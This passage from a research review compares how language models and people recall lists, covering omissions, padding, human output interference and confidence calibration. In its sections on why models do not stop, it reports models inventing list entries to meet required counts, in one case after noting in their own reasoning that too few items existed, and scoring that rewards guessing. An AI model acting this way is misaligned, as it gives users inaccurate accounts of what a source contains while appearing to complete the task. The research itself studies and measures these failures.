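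A fixed order can also cause omissions. When Gemma 3 12B listed Formula 1 champions in chronological order, some drivers were high-ranking candidates early on but never the top candidate, and the model left them out. In the five-candidate calculation, a strong item that the model passes over stays available and will probably appear later, but in a chronological list the model may move on to the next decade and not return.

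Schrader and colleagues scored each list as a whole, so they didn't measure whether later items were less accurate. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* comes closest to testing this, and the model's errors there clustered around little-known presidents, not at the end of the list. Length also seemed to matter, since the model left out no names when sorting up to 10 presidents but left out at least one in more than half of the trials with 25 or 30. However, the researchers supplied the names, and sorting names is different from recalling them.

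A simple test would be to ask a model for the same 40-item list twice, once in any order and once alphabetically, and plot both position curves. The test should exclude sets that the model already lists alphabetically and compare the total number of correct items in each list, because the alphabetical request may produce different items.

### Why a model does not stop

In the calculation, the model starts guessing because its tendency to stop is too weak. Requesting a number of items can weaken that tendency. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, measured this with 558 real documents, such as emails from which a model had to extract every request. They gave eight open-weight models a template for the answer, and in some tests the template required at least three or five entries when the document held fewer. The minimum raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%.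 In one example, the template required three requests but the email contained only one, and the model also listed an ordinary sentence and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

The minimum also affected models that had answered correctly without it. Of the lists that were exactly right when the template gave no number, 35.2% became too long when it set a minimum, compared with 5.0% when it set a maximum. Adding an instruction to list what was available if there were fewer items removed the effect on average, but the models then missed 24.3% of true items, compared with 17.0% when the template gave no number.

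Training on lists that look complete may also make a model less likely to stop. A published list usually ends because it is finished or has reached a round number, and its author rarely adds that they couldn't think of any more. Such lists therefore give a model few examples of someone stopping for lack of knowledge. This explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence. It fits the finding by Ivgi and colleagues that Llama 3 often ended its own list on time when given three short lists that did so.

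Scoring can also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess never lowers the score. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They argue that developers who train models to do well on such tests also train them to guess.

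Lists are often scored in a way that does penalise wrong items, but the penalty can be small. An example is F1, the main score in ListQA. If a list has $N$ items, of which $C$ are correct, and the reference answer has $M$ items, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N+M}$$

Adding an item that has a probability $p$ of being correct raises the expected score whenever

$$p > \frac{C}{N+M} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Suppose a model has listed four items, two of them correct, and the reference list has five. Its score is 0.44, and adding a fifth item raises the expected score if that item has more than a 22% chance of being right. This threshold is lower when the list so far is worse, so less likely guesses become worth adding. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge that ListQA doesn't reward a model for declining to answer.

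Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 90% likely to be right. The same rule could apply to each item in a list. A model would then score best by stopping once its confidence in every remaining candidate fell below the threshold.

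### Whether newer models say they have run out

Some recent models can detect when they have nothing to report, but whether they invent something anyway depends on the format of the answer. In *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), models had to describe the replies to a social media post but were given only the number of replies. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 prose answers, but in all 40 when it had to fill in a form with required fields. In a similar test about untranscribed customer calls, the form required a minimum number of complaints, but GPT-5.5 made them up in only 3 of 20 cases.

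Models from the same company also differed. In prose, Claude Opus 4.8 never invented a reaction to the post, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 98% of the time. Nine small open-weight models invented reactions in at least 60% of cases, even when they could leave any field of the form empty or report insufficient evidence.

Reasoning before the answer doesn't reliably help either. When Barali and Paudel let Qwen3.5-9B reason, the share of its lists with too many entries rose from about 45% to more than 80%. For nearly nine in ten of the overlong lists, the model wrote in its reasoning that the document had too few items, but added extra ones anyway.

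Giving a model an explicit way to decline can greatly reduce the number of items it invents. In *Depth and Autonomy* (2025), a model that had to list between one and ten pieces of evidence when none existed gave an average of 7.4 over 50 runs. When the request also offered a set phrase for declining, the model gave none in 49 of 50 runs. In contrast, most of the older models that Ivgi and colleagues tested invented more items when told to stop once they could recall no more. The difference may come from the newer model or from the clearer option to decline.

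In all three recent studies, the model could check whether the supplied text contained any more items. A model that lists birds from its training has no such text, so it may be less able to detect when it has run out.

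## What people do when they recall lists

People who list things from memory also tend to start with the easy ones, and they too run out. They then usually stop or say that they don't know, which many of the older language models did not do. Psychologists have studied this with three main tasks:

- in a *fluency* task, people draw on general knowledge to name as many members of a category as they can, such as animals;
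- in *free recall*, they study a list of words and then say as many as they can in any order;
- in *cued recall*, they study pairs of words, then see one word of each pair and try to give the other.

People choose their own order in fluency tasks and free recall, while the experimenter sets the order in cued recall. Similarly, either the model or the prompt can set the order of a generated list, and this difference affects the results just as much.

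### Easy items come first

In 1944, Bousfield and Sedgewick reported that people name members of a category quickly at first and then more and more slowly. An exponential curve describes this pattern well:

$$n(t) = c\left(1 - e^{-mt}\right)$$

Here $n(t)$ is the number of items a person has named by time $t$, $c$ is the number they would name if they went on indefinitely, and $m$ is the rate at which they approach $c$. Someone with $c = 40$ and $m = 0.7$ per minute would name about 20 animals in the first minute, 10 in the second and 5 in the third.

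The curve has this shape if every unnamed animal has the same chance of coming to mind each second. People then slow down only because fewer animals are left to name, so slowing alone doesn't show that naming some animals makes the others harder to recall.

When people list animals, some come to mind much more easily than others. Bousfield and Barclay (1950) found in *The relationship between order and frequency of occurrence of restricted associative responses* that the words many people give also tend to come early in each person's list. Psychologists have since published category norms, tables showing how many people name each member of a category. Researchers use them to estimate an item's *accessibility*, meaning how easily it comes to mind.

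People can struggle to recall an item even if they know it well. *Cognitive Modeling of Semantic Fluency Using Transformers* (Nighojkar, Khlyzova and Licato, 2022) used lists from 82 people. The median list of fruits had 18 entries, while the lists together contained 60 different fruits. For animals, the figures were 34 and 296. Most people would probably recognise many of the fruits they left out.

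The order is less predictable when people recall a list they have just studied. According to a review by Lohnas, Polyn and Kahana (2026), *Specialized recall procedures*, people who start recalling immediately usually begin with one of the last words they studied. If they do another task first, they usually begin with one of the first words. Studies disagree about whether well-learned words come before weaker ones. Brainerd and colleagues (1990) found that people often recalled weak words first, while Wixted and colleagues (1997) found that strong words came earlier and faster. The rule that easy items come first is therefore more reliable for general knowledge than for a studied list, and general knowledge is closer to what a model learns in training.

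Models seem to follow a similar rule, since Mozafari and colleagues found that they tend to list famous wrong answers before obscure ones. But a model takes about as long to write an obscure name as a famous one of the same length, so its output doesn't slow down as it runs out of answers. Researchers have to look at its probabilities instead of its speed.

### Testing people in a fixed order

When people can recall a list in any order, the hardest items often come last, so poor recall late in the list may only reflect the difficulty of those items. Recalling the earlier items may also make later ones harder to recall, an effect psychologists call *output interference*. Roediger (1974) argued in *Inhibiting effects of recall* that this effect partly explains why people can't recall everything they have stored in memory.

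To measure how recalling some items affects recall of the rest, experimenters decide which items people must recall first. Tulving and Arbuckle (1963) did this with short lists of nouns paired with numbers, and recall got worse over the course of the test. They thought the effect was limited to material people had seen moments before. *Retrieval as a Self-limiting Process*, a review by Bjork, Bjork and Caughey (2007), describes later experiments with longer lists and delays that also found the effect in long-term memory.

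In a common design, which Smith used in 1971, people study words from several categories and then receive the category names one at a time. The later a category is tested, the fewer of its words people recall. The experimenter chooses the order of the category names, so the later categories need not be harder. *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (Anderson, Bjork and Bjork, 1994) describes the decline as roughly linear and says it occurs wherever the category appeared in the study list.

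Words that come late in the test have also had more time to fade. In *Recall as a self-limiting process*, Roediger (1978) tested whether this alone could explain the decline. He gave people the names of only some of the categories they had studied. They recalled more words from those categories but fewer from the rest, and the loss grew with the number of names he gave. The delay from an unrelated task did not explain the loss.

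### How much strong and weak words suffer

Bäuml (1998), in *Strong items get suppressed, weak items do not*, tested whether output interference depends on how accessible a word is. Eighty students each studied two lists with five main categories of six words. In some lists, half of each category's words were strong, meaning people name them often in category norms, and half were moderate. The other lists combined weak and moderate words. At the test, students saw a category's name with the first letters of three of its words and had 20 seconds to recall those words, then did the same for the other three. The table shows the share of words they recalled.

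| Type of word | Among the first three in its category | Among the last three |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 74.4% | 68.8% |
| Moderate, studied with strong words | 68.5% | 61.2% |
| Moderate, studied with weak words | 65.7% | 60.2% |
| Weak | 59.3% | 62.5% |

Recall of strong and moderate words fell by 5 to 7 points when they came second. Recall of weak words rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance. Bäuml concludes that people should recall strong words first, because delay reduces recall of those words the most.

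The difference between strong and weak words in the first three positions was 15 points, more than twice the largest effect of order. So in a list that runs from strong words to weak ones, most of the decline would come from difficulty. This estimate applies to categories of six words, and interference might build up further over a list of forty.

Another problem is that people often recall a list in the order in which they studied it, so the last item they studied is also the last they recall. Mızrak and Oberauer (2026), in *Does the benefit of time for working memory arise at encoding or retrieval?*, separated study position from recall position. They showed people seven consonants, then asked for the letter at each position, either from first to last or in random order. They wanted to know why longer pauses between letters improve memory. If pauses protect letters from the effects of earlier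 recall, the letters that people recall last should gain the most.

When the test order was random, longer pauses did not help more with letters tested later. In a further experiment, people studied six nouns and knew that the test order would be random, and longer pauses did help more with nouns tested later. This fits the idea that extra time protects words against output interference, but the result evidently depends on the material and on what people expect. Experiments that test recall only from first to last cannot show this.

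### How recalling some words can block others

Rundus proposed an influential explanation in 1973, which Bjork and colleagues describe in detail. In his theory, a category name such as "fruit" has a link to each studied fruit, and some links are stronger than others. The chance of retrieving a word is its strength divided by the total strength of all the words in the category:

$$P(\text{retrieve word } i) = \frac{s_i}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}$$

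Words that the person has already recalled can come to mind again, and when one does, the person recognises it and keeps searching. Recalling a word also strengthens its link to the category, so it is more likely to come back and interfere with recalling the others. After a certain number of failures in a row, the person gives up on the category.

Suppose a category has six words that start with equal strength, recalling a word for the first time doubles its strength, and the person stops after three retrievals in a row produce no new word. The last column shows the results if recall left the strengths unchanged.

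| Words recalled so far | Chance that the next retrieval is new | Chance of giving up before finding a new word | The same chance without strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% | 13% |
| 4 | 20% | 51% | 30% |
| 5 | 9% | 75% | 58% |

This person recalls all six words only 7% of the time, compared with 25% if recall did not strengthen the links. The links to the unrecalled words are as strong as they were at the start, but the person keeps returning to the words already recalled. The theory as described does not include recall of false words, so a person who can't recall a new word stops.

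The theory also explains why hints can reduce recall. In the 1960s, the psychologist Norman Slamecka gave people some of the words from a studied list, expecting these to help them recall the others, but they recalled slightly fewer of the others than people given no hints. Roediger (1973), in *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets*, found the same when he gave people category names together with some of the words. On Rundus's account, the hints strengthen the words people have already been given and make the rest harder to recall.

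The theory is less able to explain the results for weak words in Bäuml's experiment. If recalled words crowd out the others, weak words should also become harder to recall. Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern over a longer period. People studied categories such as fruits, practised recalling half the words in some of them and took a surprise test 20 minutes later. Practice made the unpractised words in the same categories harder to recall, but mostly when those words were common members of the category. Both papers suggest that the brain actively suppresses strong competitors during recall.

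*Less we forget* gives evidence against this explanation. Practising recall of one kind of bird made other kinds harder for people to recall when the only hint was the word "bird". This difficulty disappeared when the test named the narrower group. If suppression had weakened the memories themselves, a more specific hint should not have restored them. Psychologists still disagree about the mechanism, but in this experiment the words were clearly still in memory.

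### General knowledge holds up better

Nearly all of this evidence comes from words that people studied a few minutes earlier. Aue, Criss and Prince (2015), in *Dynamic memory searches*, looked for the same effect in general knowledge. They gave 66 people 150 factual questions in random order, each with four possible answers, and showed the right answer after each response. Accuracy stayed level throughout the test, and the data favoured no change over a change by about four to one.

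The same people then answered the questions again in a new random order, and this time accuracy fell during the test. The data favoured a change by 40 to one. The decline came mainly from questions that people had got wrong the first time, where they had to remember the correction they had just seen. For questions they had got right the first time, the evidence was inconclusive. Aue and colleagues conclude that output interference affects memories of recent events much more than well-established knowledge.

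Choosing from four answers is easier than producing one, and the questions covered many topics. General knowledge may be more vulnerable when all the answers belong to one category, as in a list of birds. Anderson and colleagues cite experiments in which people had to name category members quickly from their first letters. The more they had already named, the slower they became and the more often they failed. Aue and colleagues suggest that even this effect may involve recent memory, because the items people have just named keep coming back to mind.

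Aue and colleagues' flat result over 150 questions doesn't yet show that people differ from models, for which ul Islam and colleagues found a steep drop over five questions. The two results aren't directly comparable because only Aue and colleagues put the questions in random order.

### Why output interference is different in models

Earlier output can make later output worse in both people and models, but probably for different reasons. In Rundus's theory, naming an item makes it more likely to come to mind again and makes the other items less likely to. Yan and Jia found roughly the opposite in two language models, where listing a city lowered that city's score and helped raise the scores of cities not yet listed.

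People also have to remember what they have said, whereas a model can read its earlier items in the text, although this doesn't always prevent repeats. In *Mechanisms of output interference in cued recall*, Wilson, Kellen and Criss (2019) found that 3% to 5% of people's answers in two large sets of data exactly repeated an earlier one. The older models that Ivgi and colleagues pushed to list items beyond the true answers repeated themselves far more often, but unlike the people, they had to fill 25 places.

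In Rundus's theory, correct recall is enough to cause output interference in people, so the effect is more like a length burden than error propagation. Zhao and colleagues found no length burden in the GPT-4o biographies they tested.

The closest parallel between people and models may be that hints can impair recall in both. Schrader and colleagues found that two Gemma models completed long sets, such as the popes, much less well when given several members in random order. Slamecka's hints also impaired people's recall, but only slightly. However, a random selection also disrupts the models' usual order, so the Gemma result doesn't show that the supplied names crowded out the missing ones, as Rundus's theory would predict.

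### When wrong answers appear

An *intrusion* is an item that a person recalls but that wasn't on the list. If the list contained "apple" and "pear" and the person says "plum", that is an intrusion, even though a plum is a fruit. The person has made a mistake about which words were on the list. When a model wrongly includes a bird in a list of species that breed in Iceland, the output contains a false claim about the world. Studies of intrusions are therefore only a loose guide to factual errors.

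Cued recall experiments can show whether wrong answers increase as recall gets harder. Wilson and colleagues analysed data from such experiments with 229 and 462 people. In the larger one, each person studied 20 pairs of words, did another task for 45 seconds and then typed the missing word of each pair in random order. As the test went on, people gave fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones, and left more questions unanswered.

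Precision, the share of given answers that are right, can stay the same even when the number of right answers falls. Suppose someone gives 6 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 2 blanks in the first ten questions, then 3 right answers, 1 wrong one and 6 blanks in the next ten. The number of right answers halves, but precision is 75% in both sets.

Wilson and colleagues measured the share of answers that were right directly in three further experiments, in which people had to complete 24 pairs and could type "idk" for "I don't know". In one condition of the first experiment, right and wrong answers fell at the same rate, so this share stayed constant. None of the 12 conditions across the three experiments gave strong evidence that the share declined, and in eight the evidence leaned against a decline. The statistical test could have missed a small or uneven decline because it required accuracy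 to fall steadily from one block of questions to the next.

In some conditions, the share even rose. In the third experiment, people saw the category of the missing word, such as "a relative", and had to complete several pairs from the same category in a row. Wrong answers became much less common during the run, then more common again when the category changed. The researchers suggest that the category name helped people think of candidates at first, but helped less as they used those candidates up. A model that has to keep writing would probably make more errors as it ran out of candidates.

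The results also show that people reject some of the words that come to mind. Wilson and colleagues simulated a test in which recalling a word strengthened it and nothing stopped people from repeating it. In the simulation, words already recalled turned up more and more often as wrong answers to later questions. The real data favoured, by at least 200 to one, a version of the model in which people filter out words they have already given.

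### False words late in free recall

When people recall a list in an order they choose, words that weren't on it can come late. In a 1995 experiment, Roediger and McDermott had people study lists of words that all suggest a missing word, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake" for "sleep". Many people recalled the missing word as if they had studied it, and it tended to appear towards the end of their recall.

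One explanation is that people give the words they remember well first and then move on to less certain ones. Another is that each related word they recall brings "sleep" to mind more strongly. If so, true items would help produce the false one, which is neither exhaustion nor error propagation in the usual sense. These lists are also designed to produce one particular error. Lohnas and colleagues note that healthy people rarely recall words from earlier lists in ordinary free recall.

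Such counts include only the errors that people report. To find the others, researchers use *externalized free recall*, in which people say every word that comes to mind during the test and press a key when they think a word wasn't on the list. Researchers can then distinguish the wrong words that people only think of from those they believe were on the list.

Unsworth, Brewer and Spillers used the method in 2010. People mostly thought of correct words at first, then of more and more wrong ones, and tended to stop after too many wrong ones. They were generally good at recognising the errors.

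The words that come to people's minds therefore follow much the same pattern as the lists that Ivgi and colleagues got from language models, with correct items first and wrong ones later. The main difference is that people leave out most of the wrong words, so their finished lists may show little or no decline in accuracy.

### How people withhold answers and stop

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) describe withholding an answer as a two-step decision. A person first judges how likely a candidate answer is to be right, then reports it only if that likelihood is above a threshold. The threshold depends on what is at stake, so a witness under oath should set it higher than a player in a quiz. People who may leave questions unanswered give fewer answers than people who must answer everything, but a larger share of their answers is correct.

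Kalai and colleagues' proposal to deduct points for wrong answers would also reward language models for withholding answers they are unsure of. For both people and models, the benefit depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who is equally sure of both would give fewer answers after raising their confidence threshold, without becoming more accurate.

A person recalling a list has to decide when to stop, as well as whether to withhold each answer. In Rundus's theory, people stop after several retrievals in a row produce nothing new. They can follow this rule without knowing how many items remain, but it often leads them to stop too soon. In *The role of recall time in producing hypermnesia* (1978), people recalled further items even after a long recall period, so someone who has stopped may still have items left to recall.

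A language model could use a similar rule if it generated candidates, checked each one and stopped after several failures. But in an ordinary answer, each candidate it writes becomes part of the list. A model that reasons first can test candidates before answering, but its answer may still not reflect the results, as often happened with one of Barali and Paudel's models.

The contrast between people who stop and models that keep going also depends on the request. People in free recall and fluency tasks can normally stop when they like, while Ivgi and colleagues' lists were supposed to have 25 items. Someone who had to name 25 colours in the Olympic rings might also start to guess. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also found that some newer models stop too early.

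### People and models naming animals

Several researchers have given people and models the same fluency task, usually naming animals. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison. It used lists from 82 people, who each had three minutes to name animals, and from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at eight temperature settings.

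The researchers converted the animals into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that related animals lie close together. They then measured how far each new animal was from those before it, how predictable the sizes of these steps were, and how widely the whole list was spread. On average, people took larger and less predictable steps than all three models, and their lists covered a wider range of animals. Some temperature settings brought a model close to people on one measure, but none matched people on all three measures.

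The temperature results are hard to interpret. GPT-4o's steps were not significantly different in size from people's at temperatures of 0, 0.45, 0.60 and 1.0, but were smaller at the four settings in between. A real effect of temperature would probably be smoother. Each model produced only about 30 lists per setting, too few for the lack of a significant difference to show that the model and people behave alike.

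The instructions also differed. To get more varied lists, the researchers had the models play people with 30 different occupations, while the human participants named animals as themselves. The role-play could also have narrowed some of the lists, since a model playing a farmer may name mainly farm animals.

Most importantly, the study did not measure whether the answers were true. In all three measures, "unicorn" would be just another point near "horse". The researchers also drew the length of each model's list from the lengths of people's lists. This made the measures easier to compare, but it meant that the models did not determine when their lists ended. The study therefore compares the order and variety of the animals but does not show how people and models behave when they run out of animals to name.

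*Towards a path dependent account of category fluency* (Heineman, Koenen and Varma, 2024), an earlier study with similar limits, compared the small model Llama 2 Chat 7B with 141 students, who had named an average of 36 animals each in three minutes. When the researchers gave the model the beginning of a student's list, its uncertainty about the next animal rose where students moved from one group, such as pets, to another. Students also tended to pause there, so the model's uncertainty tracked human hesitation to some extent.

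Heineman and colleagues compared the model's lists with the students' by scoring how many single animals and short sequences they shared. The students' lists scored 0.220 against one another, but the model's scored only 0.036 against the students'. When the researchers gave extra weight to animals that people often name, the model's score rose to 0.214. This suggests that people rely heavily on how common an animal is as well as on what they have just said. But the researchers took the weights from the same 141 lists they used for scoring, which would have helped the model match them.

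Heineman and colleagues also discarded any answer that was not in their catalogue of animals, so false items could not appear in their results. The more recent study by Leckie and colleagues did not examine false items either. These fluency studies support the idea that people and models organise lists similarly, but they provide no evidence that both make errors at the same positions.

Naming animals is also too easy to show much about errors, because people and models know far more animals than they need for a list of 35. A better comparison would use a category with fairly few members, all known, such as the birds that breed in Iceland. Researchers could ask birdwatchers and models to list them, once with a required number of items and once with the freedom to stop at any point, and check every answer. They could also ask the birdwatchers and models to say or write every candidate and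 mark the ones they reject. This would show whether people think of fewer false items than models late in a list or are just better at leaving them out.

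## Whether a model's confidence shows which items are wrong

When people list words, they can usually tell which of the words that come to mind are wrong, so they leave most of those out. A language model may have a similar signal even when it includes wrong items in its list. If it were less confident in wrong items than in right ones, a user could find the errors by looking for low confidence. Researchers measure confidence by examining the probabilities of an item's tokens, asking the model how sure it is, reading its internal activity, or generating the answer several times.

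### Calibration and ranking in one list

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches the share of its items that are correct. Suppose a model lists ten birds, states 80% confidence in each, and gets eight right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which two are wrong.

Finding the two wrong birds requires *ranking ability*. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The eight correct birds and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. All 16 are ties here, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

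A model can also rank well and be badly calibrated. If it gave 60% to each of the eight right birds and 50% to the two wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1, although its confidence would be far too low. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups items into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

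Here $n_b$ is the number of items in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. The error is zero for the model whose confidence is always 80% and $0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 50 = 42$ percentage points for the other model.

### How easy and hard topics inflate the AUROC

Most studies pool items from many answers before they compute the AUROC. A model can then score well just by being more confident on easy topics than on hard ones. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to all ten items on an easy topic and gets nine right, then gives 50% to all ten items on a hard topic and gets five right. Within each list the AUROC is 0.5. The pooled lists contain 84 pairs of a right and a wrong item. The right item has higher confidence in 45 of them, the wrong item in 5, and 34 are ties, so the pooled AUROC is 0.74.

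A user checking a single list needs the AUROC within that list. This is harder to measure because a list with no errors has no pairs of wrong and correct items to compare, and in a list with one error the result depends entirely on where that error ranks by confidence. Few studies of factual claims report it. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) computes the AUROC both ways, but for single tokens instead of whole facts.

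### Confidence in copying and calculation tasks

The most direct evidence comes from SALT, the benchmark whose tasks each have one computable answer. Amit and colleagues found that, for single items, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 within an output. This means that if one right and one wrong item were taken from the same answer, the model's confidence would be higher for the right one 45% to 70% of the time.

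Ranking by confidence worked better for larger units, such as a whole row of a matrix, than for single items. This comparison used pooled scores, and the advantage was small for DNA letters and larger when models had to pick out words from a passage. Combining several items may cancel some of the noise in each one's confidence, but the user then learns only which part of the answer to doubt.

SALT's position-by-position scoring probably understates how well a model's confidence shows which items are wrong. Items displaced by an earlier omission count as wrong, even though the model has good reason to be confident in them.

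Token probabilities were better than stated confidence for both calibration and ranking. The best measure for ranking was the log probability of the whole item, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. This could be a problem in lists of names because longer names score lower. If every token has a probability of 90%, a two-token name gets 81% and a five-token name gets 59%.

Reasoning made models more accurate, but it made their confidence worse at separating correct items from wrong ones. Amit and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning versions of the same models, and also tested prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They report that reasoning raised precision by 78.2% and lowered AUROC by 23.3%, both as relative changes. However, a more detailed breakdown in the same paper puts the AUROC loss at about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for step-by-step prompts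 and 11.6% for both together, so the size of the loss is less clear than its direction. From a starting AUROC of 0.70, a 23.3% loss leaves 0.54, while a 5% loss leaves 0.67.

One possible reason is that a reasoning model largely copies its final answer from its reasoning. Token probabilities would then reflect the model's certainty about what to copy, not whether the copied item is true. Reasoning models were also better calibrated, but in a statistical analysis their higher accuracy accounted for the entire difference. A model that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated when its accuracy rises from 50% to 85%, even though its confidence still doesn't show which answers are wrong.

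### Confidence in factual claims

Confidence seems to rank factual claims somewhat better than it ranks SALT's items, although most of the evidence comes from pooled scores. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven open models on biographies and two other sets of long answers. It split each answer into single claims and compared several ways of measuring confidence. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

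| Source of confidence | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the claim recurs in new answers | 0.831 | 0.773 | 0.820 |
| Asking if the claim is true | 0.745 | 0.698 | 0.793 |
| Asking for a rating from 0 to 10 | 0.711 | 0.669 | 0.798 |

The subjects of the biographies ranged from famous to obscure, which probably raised these scores. A biography's average confidence, measured by recurrence, had a rank correlation of 0.80 with its overall accuracy. The method evidently separates well-known people from obscure ones well, which may explain much of its AUROC of 0.831.

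The advantage of token probabilities over stated confidence is also less clear in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 methods on nine sets of claims, with three small open models as judges. Asking the model for a verdict had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the probability of the claim's wording. On claims taken from long answers about obscure subjects, asking was better with Llama but worse with Ministral. Vazhentsev and colleagues asked about each claim separately, which may have helped, whereas Amit and colleagues asked about all the items in an answer at once.

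Developers can also train a model to give better confidence figures. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to train a model to attach a confidence figure to each claim as it reasons, so that it can leave out claims whose figure is below a threshold.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity score highest. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label the names, dates and citations in long answers as supported or not. They trained simple classifiers to predict those labels from the activity of the model that wrote the answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with about 0.71 for measures based on token probabilities. It caught 72% of the unsupported entries and wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. At those rates, in a list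 of forty birds with eight errors, it would catch about six errors and wrongly flag about three correct birds.

These scores depend partly on how accurate the automatic labels are. A person rechecked 50 of them and disagreed with 16%. Amit and colleagues show that if a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, and right and wrong items are equally common, the measured AUROC is about $e(2A-1)$ lower than the true AUROC $A$. With 16% of the labels wrong, a perfect detector would score only about 0.84. A score of 0.90 suggests that the detector also learned some of the labeller's mistakes, although 50 checks are too few to be sure.

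Lists may also be harder for these detectors than ordinary prose. Obeso and colleagues warn that their method is less reliable when a sentence makes a false connection between real things. This error is typical in a list of birds that breed in Iceland, where a wrong entry may be a real bird that breeds elsewhere.

### Whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy

If a model's accuracy and confidence both fall as a list goes on, the user already has a warning about the later items. Whether confidence falls along with accuracy seems to depend on how researchers measure confidence.

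Token probabilities don't seem to fall as fast as accuracy does. In SALT, the calibration error of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. Calibration error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, but it was most likely too high, since accuracy was falling. Probabilities can even rise late in a list, because the total is divided among fewer remaining candidates.

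Yeh and colleagues found a similar problem within sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT. Errors were more common towards the end of a sentence, but token probabilities missed more of them there. The probabilities came from running other models on ChatGPT's text, so they don't show how confident ChatGPT was. Probabilities from Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of only 0.57. A method that carried uncertainty from earlier words over to later ones reached 0.78 and missed fewer late errors, but it also wrongly flagged more correct words.

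*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* divided answers into fifths and found that when researchers asked the model about its claims, its confidence fell from the beginning of the answer to the end with every version of this method. Confidence measured by recurrence, or how often a claim reappears in new answers, was lowest in the middle. The researchers suggest that this is because answers open and close with general statements, such as that a person is famous, which reappear in almost every new answer. A plain list has no such closing statements, so recurrence might keep falling to the end.

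A model's average confidence can fall over the course of a list and still be too high for the late items. If confidence drops from 90% to 80% while accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, confidence in the late items exceeds their accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Vazhentsev and colleagues found no general rise in errors towards the end of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, and their detectors worked about as well on late claims as on early ones. This is evidence against a position effect in short answers. They had too few answers with more than twelve claims to draw conclusions about longer answers, and they removed about a fifth of the claims because they were too vague to check on their own.

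### Whether position adds information

Late items in a list tend to be obscure, and a model may already have lower confidence in them. Position is useful as a separate warning only if it still predicts errors among items with the same confidence and the same fame. A logistic regression could test this. For item $i$ in list $j$, let $P_{ij}$ be the chance that the item is correct:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_j + b\,c_{ij} + f\,w_{ij} + g\,r_{ij}$$

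Here $c_{ij}$ is the model's confidence, $w_{ij}$ is the item's fame (measured, for instance, by the logarithm of its Wikipedia page views), and $r_{ij}$ is its relative position, from 0 at the start of the list to 1 at the end. Each list has its own starting level $a_j$, so differences between easy and hard topics can't produce a false position effect.

If $g$ is close to zero, position adds nothing to the prediction. If $g$ is −1, an item with an 80% chance of being right at the start of a list would have about a 60% chance at the end, given the same confidence and fame.

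A negative $g$ wouldn't prove that position itself causes errors. Confidence and fame are both imperfect measures of how well the model has learned an item, and position may be a third. Combining all three can help users predict which items are wrong even if moving an item would not change its accuracy, but researchers would need more evidence to explain the errors.

Fame is also hard to measure. A bird may be famous worldwide while few sources mention that it breeds in Iceland, so page views for the bird can overstate how widely that fact is reported. Invented items have no Wikipedia page, so the missing page would identify them as errors before the regression was run. Researchers should therefore analyse them separately.

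No published study seems to have run this regression on lists of facts. The rising calibration error in SALT suggests that position would add information to raw token probabilities in copying and calculation. Vazhentsev and colleagues propose that future detectors use a claim's position and the answer's length, though their results give little sign that position would help in short answers. A proper test would fit the regression on some topics, then use other topics to check whether including position improves the ranking of items within each list.

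### Recalibrating by position

If late items are less reliable than the model's confidence suggests, a developer can correct the confidence figures using fact-checked lists. The developer divides these lists into blocks of positions, groups the items in each block by confidence, and records the share of correct items in each group. For each item in a new list, the developer then replaces the model's confidence with the share from the matching group. The table shows invented results for lists of forty items.

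| Model's confidence | Items 1–10 | Items 11–25 | Items 26–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 95% | 86% | 70% |
| 70% to 89% | 84% | 70% | 52% |
| Below 70% | 65% | 48% | 30% |

An item at position 30 with a stated confidence of 92% would get a corrected confidence of 70%. The method requires checking many items. A figure of 70% based on 100 checked items still has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the table has nine such figures.

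Amit and colleagues tried a simpler version that grouped items by confidence but not by position. It greatly reduced the calibration error through most of the answer but made ranking worse, probably in part because all items in a group receive the same figure, which turns small differences in confidence into ties.

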